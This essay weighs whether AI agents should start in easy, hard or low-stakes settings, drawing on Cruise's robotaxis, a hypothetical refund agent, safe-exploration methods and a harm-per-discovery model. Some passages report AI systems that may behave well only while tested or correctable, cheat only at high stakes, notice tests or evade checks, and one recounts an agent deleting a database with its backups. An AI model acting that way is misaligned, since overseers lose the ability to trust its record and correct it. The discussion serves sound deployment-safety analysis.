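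A record from a hard city can mislead too. In 2018, according to The Information, Cruise's cars mostly kept to the northeastern quarter of San Francisco, the busiest part of the city, but the company had blacklisted some intersections there with faint traffic lights, roundabouts and merging lanes. Before a demonstration for journalists, it trimmed at least one bush that might have made the cars swerve. A developer under pressure to show progress may gradually make a hard setting easier, and its record will then reflect the easier version.

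Cruise also drew more confidence from its million driverless miles, nearly all of them in San Francisco, than they justified. It reported 54% fewer collisions than human ride-hail drivers had in the city, and only one collision with a reported injury. By the same reasoning as the 3/*n* rule, one injury in a million miles gives a 95% upper limit of about 4.7 per million. RAND's calculation used a national human rate of 0.77 per million, though a fair rate for San Francisco would be higher. On this record, Cruise's cars could have been much safer than human drivers or much more dangerous. Cruise acknowledged that its statistical power was still limited, but called the results "compelling evidence" of safer roads.

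The City and County of San Francisco's *Supplemental Comments & Updated Recommendations* (2023) also argued that the company's crash rates left out incidents in which cars stopped in front of fire engines and buses or failed to yield to them. A hard setting produces many failures, but a developer can't learn from failures like these unless it records them.

### Whether competence on hard tasks covers easy ones

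If an agent can handle the worst cases, it can probably handle the rest. Cruise said its years in San Francisco would give it a "head start in any city". Dan Ammann, then president of General Motors, predicted that rivals would struggle to catch up because his company was tackling the toughest environments.

The best evidence for starting in hard settings is Cruise's expansion in 2022. Vogt says the company went from having no maps, chargers or test vehicles in Austin to a working driverless service in about 90 days (IoT World Today, *Cruise Launches in Phoenix and Austin*). San Francisco had taken years. But part of the difference was regulatory. Vogt said Cruise needed 33 months to get its approvals for San Francisco and three weeks for the next cities (Wessling, 2022, *Cruise expanding robotaxi service to 2 more cities*).

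The expansion also showed that driving in San Francisco had not prepared the cars for everything. Cruise spent a few weeks collecting local data and retraining its models before they met its targets in a new city. Vogt was pleased to find that data from Phoenix and Austin then improved the driving in San Francisco. That data would have added little if San Francisco had already covered everything in the easier cities.

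Easy settings can contain dangers that are rare in hard ones. Crowe reports that Cruise's 2021 permit to carry the public in San Francisco limited its cars to 30 miles per hour and to the hours between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m. Driving under those limits prepares a car poorly for a fast, empty suburban road, because a car needs about four times the distance to brake from 60 miles per hour as from 30. In March 2018, an Uber test car with a safety driver killed a pedestrian at nearly 40 miles per hour in Tempe, a suburb of Phoenix. Streetsblog SF's *If Self-Driving Cars Aren't Safer Than Human Drivers* (2018) noted that Uber's programme had driven only a few million miles by itself, while human drivers in the United States travelled about 86 million miles for every traffic death.

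For software agents, the equivalent danger may be a long run without supervision. Employees are likely to check often on an agent that handles disputes, but they may let one that pays routine refunds run unattended all weekend. A fault that appears only after thousands of uninterrupted payments might never show up while the agent handles disputes.

Habits from hard work can also cause mistakes on easy work. An agent that has learned to suspect fraud in disputed cases might start refusing honest customers. Suppose that practice on disputes cuts its failure rate there from 20% to 5% but raises its failure rate on routine refunds from 0.5% to 2.5%. If nine requests in ten are routine, its overall failure rate goes up from 2.45% to

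0.9 × 2.5% + 0.1 × 5% = 2.75%.

The large improvement on disputes does not make up for a small decline on the tasks that take up most of the agent's time. A developer who starts with hard settings therefore has to test the agent on easy tasks too before assuming it can do them.

### Too many failures to diagnose

Failures in hard settings often have several causes. In December 2017, a Cruise car in San Francisco began to move into the lane to its left, behind a minivan. When the minivan slowed, the car returned to its own lane, where a motorcycle was already passing. They collided at low speed and the motorcyclist fell. Police held the motorcyclist responsible, but The Information reported that Cruise executives were concerned about how the car had behaved. Engineers could have blamed its prediction of what the minivan would do, its decision to turn back or its failure to allow for the motorcycle.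 Changing any one of these might have created a new problem elsewhere.

General Motors regards such combinations as a benefit of city testing, because cars will eventually have to deal with them. It handles the problem of diagnosis with a fixed procedure. The car records each time the safety driver takes over, and engineers change the software and replay the situation in simulation to check that the new version handles it better before using it on the road. In 2019, Vogt described the work as sorting failures into categories and fixing "thousands of little things", and said that no single problem dominated.

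This makes many failures manageable as long as engineers can reproduce them. It works less well where other people's reactions matter, since a simulated motorcyclist may not brake when a real one would. Critics of systems that learn their behaviour from data also told The Information that engineers would struggle to find the exact cause of a mistake. Cruise's system was almost entirely of this kind by 2022. Retraining such a system on more examples can remove a fault without anyone understanding it. A small team in a hard setting could easily collect failures faster than it can investigate them, and the extra failures would harm people without teaching the team anything.

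### People who did not choose the experiment

Cruise at first offered rides only to its own employees, who could decline, but other road users could not choose whether to share the streets with its cars. Understanding AI's *Do driverless cars have a first responder problem?* discusses more than 60 San Francisco fire department reports from 2023 of incidents involving Cruise or Waymo cars. Some incidents were trivial, but in others the cars got in firefighters' way. The two companies had driven more than 4 million miles in the city that year, so there was about one report every 67,000 miles. That rate is low, but the people affected included patients and firefighters in emergencies.

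Some critics wanted the cars kept on test tracks, and city transportation officials asked state regulators to slow their expansion, as Fortune (2023) reported. Vogt replied that Cruise had invited scrutiny and shown it could work with cities. A company spokesman apologised for the inconvenience but said people should weigh it against the deaths and injuries human drivers cause, according to Anchorage Daily News' *San Francisco is a postcard from a driverless car future* (2023). Cruise also cited a RAND projection that cars only 10% safer than the average human driver could prevent 600,000 deaths in the United States over 35 years.

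With so many lives at stake, even a short delay would matter. But this reply justifies starting in a hard city only if doing so brings safe cars sooner, and failures there can slow a company down. Mission Local (2023) reported that by September 2023 Cruise had halved its San Francisco fleet at the request of California's motor vehicle department after several widely publicised incidents. The next month one of its cars struck and dragged a pedestrian, and the company has since shut down. Waymo, which started in the easier suburbs, says it had driven 271.3 million driverless miles by June 2026, including 82.4 million in the San Francisco Bay Area. The two companies differed in much besides their first city, so comparing them can't settle the matter, but the comparison does not support Vogt's forecast.

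Supporters also reply that a hard start need not be reckless. General Motors promised to deploy cars only where they met its performance thresholds, and Cruise said it began with small, contained amounts of risk and expanded as performance improved. Both measures reduce the harm but give up some of the speed that made a hard start attractive. If a company waits until its cars rarely fail in San Francisco, it may wait for years, and it is no longer starting in a hard setting. Running only a few cars at night also means encountering fewer of the events the company hoped to learn from.

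A shop could at least ask the people most affected, by letting customers with a disputed refund choose between a quick decision by the agent, with a right of appeal, and a slower one by an employee. Customers who choose the agent may have simpler disputes or less money at stake than those who don't, so the agent's record with them would probably look better than its record with all customers.

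## The case for choosing by stakes and adjusting as results come in

A third view holds that settings should be ranked by the stakes of a failure, rather than by how often the agent will fail, as easy-first and hard-first supporters rank them. A shop loses less from 100 mistaken refunds of $5 than from one of $5,000. On this view, the agent should start where failures are frequent enough to learn from, do little harm, and are easy to notice and reverse. The shop should give it few tasks at first and expand only under rules written in advance.

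### Where the view comes from

The oldest source for this view is David Collingridge, a scholar of technology policy, who described a "dilemma of control" in 1980. Early in a technology's life, people can still change it but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge's answer was to prefer decisions whose mistakes people can discover quickly and undo easily (Croy, 1996, *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*). *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018) describes a related recommendation to build systems from many small units instead of a few large ones, which leaves more options open.

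In recent guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate, six cyber security agencies advise organisations to classify an agent's actions by potential impact, likelihood and reversibility, and to choose safeguards accordingly. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) describes an agent that could run a whole data-repair workflow alone. Its owners kept it under human supervision because one of its repair jobs could corrupt other data, but they did not restrict it further because people could check its output against known facts and reverse its repairs. The owners could later give it more or less freedom without reassessing its abilities.

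Stakes depend partly on an agent's permissions, which the developer controls. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), which covers agents that run computer networks, observes that an agent that only gives advice mainly wastes people's time when it fails, while an agent that can carry out changes may make unsafe ones.

None of these sources recommends looking for frequent failures. That idea comes from hard-first supporters such as Vogt, who wanted more examples to work on. No one seems to advocate the complete view, and the procedure below combines the two sets of ideas.

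Croy objects that making mistakes easy to correct costs money, and that nobody can estimate how much is worth spending while a technology is new. In 1908, for example, nobody could have worked out the cost of monitoring air pollution from cars. But Croy adds that in 1990 people could forecast the effects of the electric car much better. A refund agent is more like the electric car, because shops already know what mistaken refunds cost them. The developer of an agent that does entirely new work would have to guess at the stakes.

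### Choosing between three settings

The procedure has five steps:

1. List the settings where the agent could start.
2. Rate each one for failure rate, stakes, detection probability and reversibility.
3. Choose one, then set a volume cap (the most tasks the agent may do in a day) and a stop rule (the results that will make people pause it).
4. Run the agent under those rules.
5. Widen its work, hold it where it is or retreat to a safer setting, according to conditions fixed in step 3.

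Suppose that the shop is considering three settings and makes these estimates:

| Setting | Failure rate | Average harm per failure | Failures noticed | Can the shop undo a failure? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine refunds of any amount, paid to cards | 0.5% | $60 | 30% | Seldom |
| Disputed refunds up to $25, paid as store credit | 20% | $5 | 90% | Usually, by cancelling unspent credit |
| Disputed refunds above $500, paid to cards | 20% | $300 | 50% | Seldom |

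Few customers report that a shop has paid them too much, so most mistakes on routine refunds go unnoticed. Mistakes on the small disputes are likely to be caught because an employee can check every dispute the next day, before most customers have spent the credit.

In 1,000 routine refunds, the agent would make about five mistakes, costing $300 in total, and the shop would notice one or two of them. In 1,000 small disputes, it would make about 200 mistakes, costing $1,000, and the shop would notice 180. The same number of mistakes on large disputes would cost $60,000. Small disputes are the best place to start if seeing about 180 more mistakes is worth an extra $700 to the shop. Ranking by difficulty would not separate small disputes from large ones, since the agent fails equally often on both.

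But an average can hide the worst failures. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) warns that most agent failures are harmless but some are catastrophic. If one mistake in 1,000 on small disputes cost $20,000, for instance by exposing customers' data, the average harm would be about $25 instead of $5. The shop would probably not learn this from its first 200 mistakes, since the chance that they would include such a case is only 18%.

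The shop should therefore limit the worst case directly, for example with a payment system that rejects any credit above $25 and a customer database that shows the agent one order at a time. Testing can't replace such limits where a failure could be disastrous. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) cites an aviation target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. By the 3/*n* rule, showing that an aircraft meets this target would take three billion flight hours without such an error.

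### A cap, a stop rule and a gate

The shop might cap the agent at 50 small disputes a day. Even if the agent wrongly approved every one, it would give away no more than $1,250 in credit. At a 20% failure rate, it would make about ten mistakes a day, and would make 20 or more by chance on only about one day in 1,000. The shop could reasonably pause the agent if employees find 20 mistakes in a day, or as soon as they find one serious failure, such as sending a customer's address to a stranger.

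A gate is a set of conditions the agent must meet before its work expands. The 3/*n* rule works only when no failures have been recorded, so here it can apply only to serious failures. To rule out a serious failure rate above 1 in 200 with 95% confidence, the shop needs 600 refunds without a serious failure, or 667 if employees notice only nine in ten of them.

The shop should fix ordinary mistakes first, then freeze the agent and start counting, because each repair changes the agent. The method in *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) also freezes a proposed change before testing it.

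If the shop allows two attempts at the gate, it has to halve the 5% chance of a lucky pass to 2.5% for each attempt, which replaces 3/*n* with −ln(0.025)/*n*, or about 3.7/*n*. Each attempt then needs about 820 refunds, which take 17 days at 50 a day. The shop could fix these rules in advance:

- **Widen** if there are no serious failures in 820 refunds and employees find ordinary mistakes in fewer than 15%.
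- **Hold** if the agent misses either condition at the first attempt. The shop repairs it and starts a new count.
- **Retreat** if it misses either condition at the second attempt. An employee then has to approve every refund again.

This gate will often hold back a good agent. An agent with a serious failure rate of 1 in 1,000, a fifth of what the shop allows, would still fail the gate about half the time. The shop could allow one serious failure, but it would then need a longer run to reach the same confidence.

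### How far to widen in one step

If the agent passes, the shop could raise the limit on disputed refunds from $25 to $50, $75 or $500, but it needs some reason to think the next limit is safe before trying it. Machine-learning researchers call this problem safe exploration. *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) introduced an algorithm for it called SafeOpt. One intended use was choosing patterns of electrical stimulation for patients with spinal cord injuries. Doctors can't experiment freely with these patterns because a bad one may be painful.

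SafeOpt looks for the option with the best average result without trying any whose average result is below a safety threshold, *h*. It starts with at least one option that people already know is safe. It also assumes that results change smoothly, so the results of two options can differ by at most *L* times the distance between them. If *x* is an option the algorithm already counts as safe, and its average result is at least *ℓ*(*x*), then a new option *x*′ also counts as safe when

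*ℓ*(*x*) − *L* × *d*(*x*, *x*′) ≥ *h*,

where *d*(*x*, *x*′) is the distance between the two. The left-hand side is the worst result that *x*′ could have if the smoothness assumption is true.

For the shop, the options are refund limits, and the result is the average loss per refund, which has to stay below a ceiling instead of above a threshold. Suppose that the ceiling is $4, and that the first run shows with high confidence that the average loss at the $25 limit is no more than $1.50. The shop assumes that each extra dollar on the limit adds at most 5 cents to the average loss. It can then raise the limit by $50, to $75, because

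$1.50 + 50 × $0.05 = $4.

If a run at $75 shows an average loss of at most $2.50, the same calculation allows a limit of $105. The steps become smaller as losses approach the ceiling.

SafeOpt also picks which safe option to try next. Among those that might be the best or might show that further options are safe, it picks the one whose result is most uncertain. A shop following this approach would test few more refunds at $25 once it knew the loss there fairly well. It would test near the edge of the range it knows to be safe, where results can extend that range.

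Sui and colleagues proved that, if its assumptions hold, SafeOpt has a high probability of never trying an unsafe option and of finding one close to the best it can safely reach. They tested it on film ratings, counting any film the user rated below the overall average as unsafe. For one user, a standard algorithm with no safety rule suggested an unsafe film on its fourth try, while SafeOpt's first four suggestions were all safe. They also ran SafeOpt on recorded muscle responses from rats with spinal injuries, where it explored a large part of the options it could safely reach and very rarely chose an unsafe one.

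The guarantee covers the average result of an option, so a single refund can still go badly wrong. It also holds only if trying one option doesn't change the results of the others. That may not be true for a refund agent if customers discover which stories get refunds approved and tell other people. Sui and colleagues mention earlier work that handles such lasting effects by allowing only behaviour the system can recover from, but they note that such behaviour doesn't always exist.

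### When results are not smooth

The calculation fails if the average loss jumps suddenly. Suppose organised fraudsters ignore refunds below $100 because they aren't worth the effort. The average loss might rise gently up to that point and then jump to $10. The shop couldn't predict the jump from its results at $25 and $75, and a limit of $105 would be acceptable by its calculation.

A developer usually can't check the smoothness assumption beforehand. SafeOpt calculates its uncertainty using an assumed limit on how irregular the unknown results can be. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) finds that engineers seem unable to derive this limit from what they normally know, and that setting it too low can easily make the algorithm choose unsafe options. Setting it very high to be cautious can leave the algorithm "getting stuck", because no new option counts as safe.

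*Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) concludes that nobody can currently ensure that safe Bayesian optimization algorithms are safe in practice while they depend on the limit on irregularity. It describes a version that uses only the maximum rate of change, *L*, and a bound on random error. But *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) points out that *L* is similarly difficult to estimate, and instead tries to estimate the limit on irregularity from the data.

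A volume cap is useful because it doesn't depend on smoothness. With a cap of 50 refunds a day and a limit of $105 per refund, the agent can pay out at most $5,250 before employees check its work, whatever the fraudsters do. The shop can use the smoothness calculation to choose the next step and the cap to limit the damage if the calculation is wrong.

### Shadow mode and canary releases

One common way for software companies to limit the damage when trying a new version on live work is shadow mode, in which the new version receives the same requests as the current one but its decisions have no effect. A shop could run its agent this way alongside its employees and compare their decisions. *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) recommends shadow mode as a step between isolated tests and real use because it shows how the new version responds to real inputs.

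In shadow mode, employees don't need to see the agent's proposals, so they can't approve them out of habit as they might in a supervised trial. But when the agent and an employee disagree, someone still has to decide who was right. In a long dispute with a customer, the comparison is also no longer reliable once the agent's message differs from the employee's, because the customer replies only to the employee.

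In a canary release, the new version handles a small share of real traffic before it handles the rest. *Evidence-Governed Adoption* suggests also limiting how many actions it can take and how long it can run. The team sets the conditions for success beforehand and restores the old version if the new one doesn't meet them.

A canary release limits the number of failures, but not how serious each one is. If the shop sends the agent a random 5% of all refunds, the sample will include about 5% of the large disputes. It will represent the target mix, but it will also expose the shop to its most expensive mistakes. The shop could instead sample only from disputes under $25, but it would then learn nothing directly about the large ones. A small sample also takes longer to collect. If the shop handles 1,000 refunds a week, a 5% canary would take more than 16 weeks to reach 820 refunds.

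*Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) adds shadow mode and then a canary release to a staged sequence much like the one Reid and colleagues recommend. Autonomy and stakes rise together across its stages, which is close to the stakes-based view, but the paper does not favour settings with frequent failures.

Restoring an old version of an agent does not undo what the new version has already done. *Evidence-Governed Adoption* therefore calls for ways to compensate for irreversible actions. For example, a shop might reimburse a customer whom the agent wrongly charged.

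The means of correction can also fail. *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (Yudkowsky, 2026) gives the example of Viking 1, a NASA Mars lander that received software updates by radio. In 1982, an update meant to protect its battery overwrote the software that pointed its antenna. The lander could no longer receive a correction, and NASA permanently lost contact with it. PocketOS had a similar problem when its agent deleted the backups along with the database. Before rating a setting as reversible, a shop should check that the agent can't damage the backups or other means of reversing a failure.

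### Whether good conduct at low stakes carries over

The main objection to the stakes-based view is that an agent may behave differently when the stakes are high than when they are low. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, compares AI with cars in *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure*. Drivers can test a new car on quiet roads, where a steering fault will probably appear before it can kill anyone. Karnofsky worries that an advanced AI system, unlike a car, could behave better because it is being tested.

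He describes two ways this might happen. In the "Lance Armstrong problem", named after the cyclist who hid his doping for years, a system that seems to have become more honest may only have become better at avoiding detection. In the "King Lear problem", a system behaves well while people can still modify it or shut it down, and changes once they can't. The name comes from Shakespeare's Lear, who misjudged his daughters because he relied on what they said before he gave them his kingdom.

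Yudkowsky makes the same point with money. Lending someone ten dollars doesn't show whether you can trust them with a billion, because a thief can wait until the theft is worthwhile. The 3/*n* rule would fail if the refund agent behaved the same way. An agent that cheats only on refunds above $1,000 would pass a gate of small disputes, whether the gate had 820 of them or 8 million.

Results can fail to transfer even when an agent is honest. Yudkowsky cites the Mars Observer, a NASA probe lost in 1993, three days before it was due to enter orbit. The best explanation is that fuel vapours leaked through a valve and built up over 11 months in zero gravity, conditions that tests on Earth could not have fully reproduced. Similarly, an honest refund agent may handle $25 disputes well but be unprepared for the professional fraud that $1,000 disputes attract.

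Yudkowsky is mainly concerned with superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He argues that humanity will get only one real attempt at it, because a serious enough failure would leave nobody to try again. Others call this the "first critical try". In *On first critical tries in AI alignment*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith replies that people do sometimes succeed at difficult things on the first attempt, as with the Moon landing, by first working in lower-stakes situations that are similar enough to teach them what they need. He thinks the real dispute is whether AI allows this. He also recommends trying to ensure that no single AI system can ever take over the world, which would remove one kind of critical try.

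Other replies emphasise what people can learn beforehand. In a comment quoted under *Irretrievability*, Sam Marks suggests that AI systems may try to deceive people before they are good at it, which would give developers some chances to catch and correct them. Yudkowsky does not deny that people can learn something from earlier systems. As another commenter pointed out, the disagreement is about how much of what they learn will transfer to later ones, and neither the Moon landing nor the Mars Observer can settle that question for AI.

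Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* proposes using many different checks as a partial answer, so that a system would have to evade all of them to hide bad intentions. The checks include studying the system's internal workings and giving it artificial opportunities to misbehave. If any check finds a problem, developers return to an earlier stage of training and try again. Anthropic acknowledges that each repetition may favour systems that escape the checks, and that the approach may stop working for systems much more capable than people. A shop that keeps repairing its agent until it passes the same test runs a smaller version of the first risk, because it may end up with an agent whose faults the test misses.

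The shop could mix staged $1,000 disputes into the refund agent's ordinary work and withhold the payments. This would reveal both hidden cheating and honest incompetence, but only if the agent can't tell the staged cases from real ones, and some agents have shown signs of noticing tests. The shop should therefore treat real $1,000 disputes as a new setting with its own cap, even if the agent has a clean record on small ones. A cap of five a day would limit payouts to $5,000 before anyone checked, but the agent would need more than five months to complete 820 refunds. The shop might reasonably decide to leave those disputes to its employees.

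## Does a hard setting cost more harm for each failure found?

A fair comparison of hard and easy settings has to count the harm done for each failure found, as well as the harm per task. An agent fails more often in a hard setting, so it probably does more harm per task there. But if the developer stops and repairs the agent as soon as someone notices a failure, the agent does fewer tasks in a hard setting before the repair.

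The simple model below makes that comparison. It is original, with no published source, and nobody has tested it against real releases.

### Harm before anyone notices

Suppose that the agent fails on each task with probability *p*, and that people notice each failure with probability *d*. Each task then has a probability *pd* of producing a failure that someone notices, so the first noticed failure takes 1/(*pd*) tasks on average. Over that many tasks, the agent fails

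*p* × 1/(*pd*) = 1/*d* times.

If each failure does harm *h*, the average harm up to and including the first noticed failure is *h*/*d*.

The failure rate cancels out. If people notice half of all failures, it takes two failures on average to find one, whether they happen minutes or weeks apart.

The agent doesn't stop at once, however. If it handles *r* tasks a day and the response delay is *L* days, it fails another *p* × *r* × *L* times before anyone stops or fixes it. The total is

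harm per discovery = *h*/*d* + *p* × *r* × *L* × *h*.

The second term does grow with the failure rate. Suppose people notice half of all failures, each failure costs $100, and the response takes two days.

| Setting | Failure rate | Tasks a day | Days to first noticed failure | Harm up to then | Harm during the delay | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 | 20 | $200 | $20 | $220 |
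| Hard | 1 in 200 | 1,000 | 0.4 | $200 | $1,000 | $1,200 |
| Hard, fewer tasks | 1 in 200 | 100 | 4 | $200 | $100 | $300 |

At full volume, the hard setting finds a failure 19.6 days sooner but does $980 more harm, or $50 for each day saved. At 100 tasks a day, it finds a failure 16 days sooner and does $80 more harm, or $5 for each day saved. A faster response also reduces the harm. If the developer could pause the agent within a tenth of a day, the hard setting would do $250 of harm per failure found, even at 1,000 tasks a day.

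In this model, difficulty and volume are interchangeable, because both the waiting time and the harm depend on *p* × *r*, the number of failures a day. An agent doing 20 hard tasks a day would take 20 days and cost $220 per discovery, the same as an agent doing 1,000 easy ones. A developer worried about frequent failures can therefore choose a hard setting and slow the agent down. But the agent would do much less useful work in those 20 days, completing 400 tasks instead of 20,000.

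### Stakes, detection and relevance

Stakes affect the harm per discovery more than difficulty does. Making the tasks 50 times harder raised it about 5.5 times, from $220 to $1,200. If each failure in the hard setting cost $10,000 instead of $100, the harm per discovery would be 100 times higher, at $120,000. Cutting the volume to 100 tasks a day would reduce that to $30,000, but even an instant response could not bring it below $20,000.

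The hard setting can instead cost less per discovery if employees notice more of its failures. They are likely to check less often on easy work. Suppose they notice 90% of failures in the hard setting and 10% in the easy one, and each failure again costs $100. The easy setting then costs $1,020 per discovery and takes 100 days, while the hard setting at 100 tasks a day costs about $211 and takes just over two days.

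The shop's three possible settings show both effects. Before counting any response delay, a noticed failure costs $60/0.3 = $200 on routine refunds, $5/0.9 = about $5.60 on small disputes and $300/0.5 = $600 on large disputes. With 50 refunds a day and a one-day response, the total is about $215 for routine refunds and $56 for small disputes. Finding a failure therefore costs less on small disputes than on routine refunds, even though small disputes are much harder.

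A discovery is also worth more if the failure would matter in general use. Let *w* be the share of noticed failures that would matter in the target mix. Ignoring the delay, the harm before the first relevant discovery is *h*/(*dw*). If one in ten failures found in the easy setting is relevant, and eight in ten of those found in the hard setting are, that harm is $2,000 in the easy setting and $250 in the hard one. If the shares were reversed, the easy setting would cause less harm before the first relevant discovery.

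In *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability*, Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues (1998) compared testing software by hunting for failures with testing it by imitating normal use and waiting for failures to appear. They judged each method by how reliable the program would be after programmers had fixed whatever the tests found. Each method did better in some cases. The method that found more failures sometimes left the program less reliable than the other did, because it found trivial problems that would rarely occur in use.

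Some faults in real software cause failures far more often than others. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) describes a study of nine large IBM products in which about a third of the observed faults each caused a failure roughly once in 5,000 years. In Zhao's example, removing 100 such faults prevents 0.02 failures a year, while removing one fault that causes a failure every five years prevents 0.2. A hard setting that mainly exposed the rarely triggered faults would lead to many repairs but little improvement in reliability.

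### What a clean record can hide

The easy-setting agent in the table has a 74% chance of completing 3,000 tasks without a failure, since (1 − 1/10,000)³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.74. If people notice only half its failures, its record has an 86% chance of looking clean. The limit the 3/*n* rule gives for such a record applies only to the easy setting. The same agent would fail about 15 times in 3,000 hard tasks, and its chance of completing them all without failing is about three in ten million.

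More sophisticated statistics don't solve this problem. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) describes a common Bayesian estimate that starts by treating every failure rate as equally likely. After *n* tasks with *k* failures, the estimated rate is (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After 3,000 tasks without a failure, the estimate is about 1 in 3,000, which is cautious for the easy setting, where the true rate is 1 in 10,000, but 15 times too low for the hard setting. Zhao points out that two people can run the same program and experience different failure rates because they use it differently.

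Even within one setting, a small test can miss failures that occur only occasionally on a given task. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five language models 313 harmful requests, such as asking how to write an email that tricks people into revealing their bank details. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it answered each one once. When it answered each one 10,000 times, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. The requests were deliberately harmful and the models were older, so we can infer little about refunds from these percentages. But any agent that handles a million tasks a day will have a one-in-a-million failure about once a day.

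*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) tries to predict this growth in risk from a limited set of test queries. Its forecasts depend on the test queries resembling those users will send later, so a developer could not safely apply a forecast based on routine refunds to disputed ones.

A developer who expands too fast because of a clean record can lose more money when the agent fails. If the shop gives the agent 10,000 hard tasks a day, a two-day response delay costs $10,000, compared with $100 at 100 tasks a day. *Automating Staged Rollout with Reinforcement Learning* (2022), which models the release of software to growing shares of its users, likewise assumes that a failure at an early stage causes less downtime than one at a later stage. A shop can start with easy tasks and still avoid the $10,000 loss if it introduces disputed refunds as slowly as it would have at the start.

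### When the assumptions fail

The model treats each task as independent, but real failures often come in streaks. For example, a badly worded policy update might make the agent misjudge every refund until someone corrects it. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) allows for this by giving a program a separate probability of failing when its previous run failed. If this probability is 90% and the overall failure rates in the table stay the same, failures come in streaks of about ten, and when someone notices a failure, the agent is probably in the middle of a streak.

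At 1,000 tasks a day, the harm per discovery rises to about $1,120 in the easy setting and $2,090 in the hard one. The difference is still nearly $1,000, but the harm in the hard setting is now less than twice that in the easy one, down from more than five times. The wait grows from 20 days to about 110 in the easy setting, and from 0.4 days to about 2.2 in the hard one. Failures that come in runs therefore favour releasing in the hard setting first if time matters. They also make a clean record weaker evidence, because the easy-setting agent now has a 97% chance of completing 3,000 tasks without a failure.

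The model also assumes that every failure does the same harm. If harder tasks tend to involve more money, which is plausible for refunds, this assumption understates the harm in the hard setting, and correcting it favours easy-first release. Within one setting, the formula still works with averages, but it doesn't show which failures people will find. Suppose 90% of failures cost $10 each and people notice 55% of them, while the other 10% cost $910 each and people notice only 5% of them. The average harm is still $100 and people still notice half of all failures, so the agent still does $200 of harm on average by the first discovery. But only one discovery in 100 is of a $910 failure, and by the time people find one, the agent has done $20,000 of harm on average. This favours whichever setting makes expensive failures easier to notice.

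A shop can learn which failures are expensive only if it records what kind each one was. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, studied a safety monitor that can either brake for no reason or fail to brake when it should. They found that logs that record the number of failures but not their kind can lead to dangerously optimistic claims, even when analysts try to use them cautiously. For a refund agent, the equivalent would be a log that doesn't distinguish payments to thieves from refusals to honest customers.

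The $1,000 of harm during the delay in the hard setting comes from ten failures, which the model counts as repeats of a known fault. Suppose instead that the agent has ten equally common faults. About nine of the ten failures then come from other faults, and people find three or four new faults among them. The total harm of $1,200 therefore leads to four or five discoveries, at about $260 each, which is close to the $220 in the easy setting. So hard-first release looks better when the agent has many faults, as long as the team can investigate several at once. If a single fault causes most of the failures, or the team is already overwhelmed, the extra failures lead to few new discoveries.

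Repairs may not work either. Frankl and colleagues assume that a change to a program introduces no new failures, but acknowledge that this is not always true. If half of all repairs fail and the shop has to find each of those faults again, the cost of removing a fault doubles to $440 in the easy setting and $600 in the hard setting at 100 tasks a day. The gap in harm widens from $80 to $160, which favours easy-first release. But the shop can detect a bad repair much faster in the hard setting. By the 3/*n* rule, adjusted for people noticing only half of all failures, confirming that a repair has lowered the failure rate takes about 60,000 easy tasks (60 days at 1,000 a day) or 1,200 hard ones (12 days at 100 a day). Hard-first release loses some of this advantage if faults in hard tasks are more difficult to diagnose.

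Finally, the formula adds harms together as if they were all money. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), a proposed method for deciding whether an AI system is safe enough to use, instead keeps harms such as loss of privacy or dignity in separate categories and forbids some outcomes whatever the business would gain. If a refund agent sends a customer's address to a violent former partner, no number of payment errors found with little financial loss makes up for it. This objection favours settings where the agent can cause only financial losses, whether the tasks are easy or hard. The formula is most useful in those settings.

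### Catastrophes and harm budgets

An average is a poor guide when one failure could ruin the business. In the examples at 1,000 tasks a day, the agent fails 2.2 times per discovery in the easy setting and 12 times in the hard one. If one failure in 1,000 is catastrophic in both settings, the chance of a catastrophe before the first repair is about 0.2% in the easy setting and 1.2% in the hard one. A company that could not survive the loss should compare these percentages instead of the averages of $220 and $1,200. The lower chance of catastrophe favours releasing the agent in the easy setting first.

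The comparison reverses if catastrophes have little to do with difficulty. The coding agent that deleted PocketOS's database was doing a routine job. Suppose an accident like this happens once in a million tasks of either kind. Each discovery takes 22,000 tasks in the easy setting and 2,400 in the hard one, including the response delay, so the chances of a catastrophe are about 2.2% and 0.24%. An agent can therefore be more likely to cause a catastrophe during a long run of easy tasks that makes it look safe than during a short, difficult trial.

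Some release methods directly limit the chance of a large loss. *Balancing Risk and Reward* (Li, Mao and Bojinov, 2023) proposes one in which a company sets a harm budget and the highest acceptable chance of exceeding it. After each stage, an algorithm uses the results so far to calculate how many more users can safely receive the new version. *Safely and Quickly Deploying New Features with a Staged Rollout Framework* (2019) describes a similar method, which widens a release as fast as a fixed limit on cost and risk allows.

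A budget can change the decision. Suppose the shop wants to spend no more than $500 on its first discovery and every failure costs exactly $100. Its chance of overspending is about 4% in the easy setting, 8% in the hard setting at 100 tasks a day and 98% in the hard setting at 1,000. If it will accept no more than a 5% chance, it has to reject the hard setting even at 100 tasks a day, where the average cost is only $300. Cutting the volume to 45 hard tasks a day would bring the chance just below 5% but lengthen the wait for the first noticed failure to about nine days.

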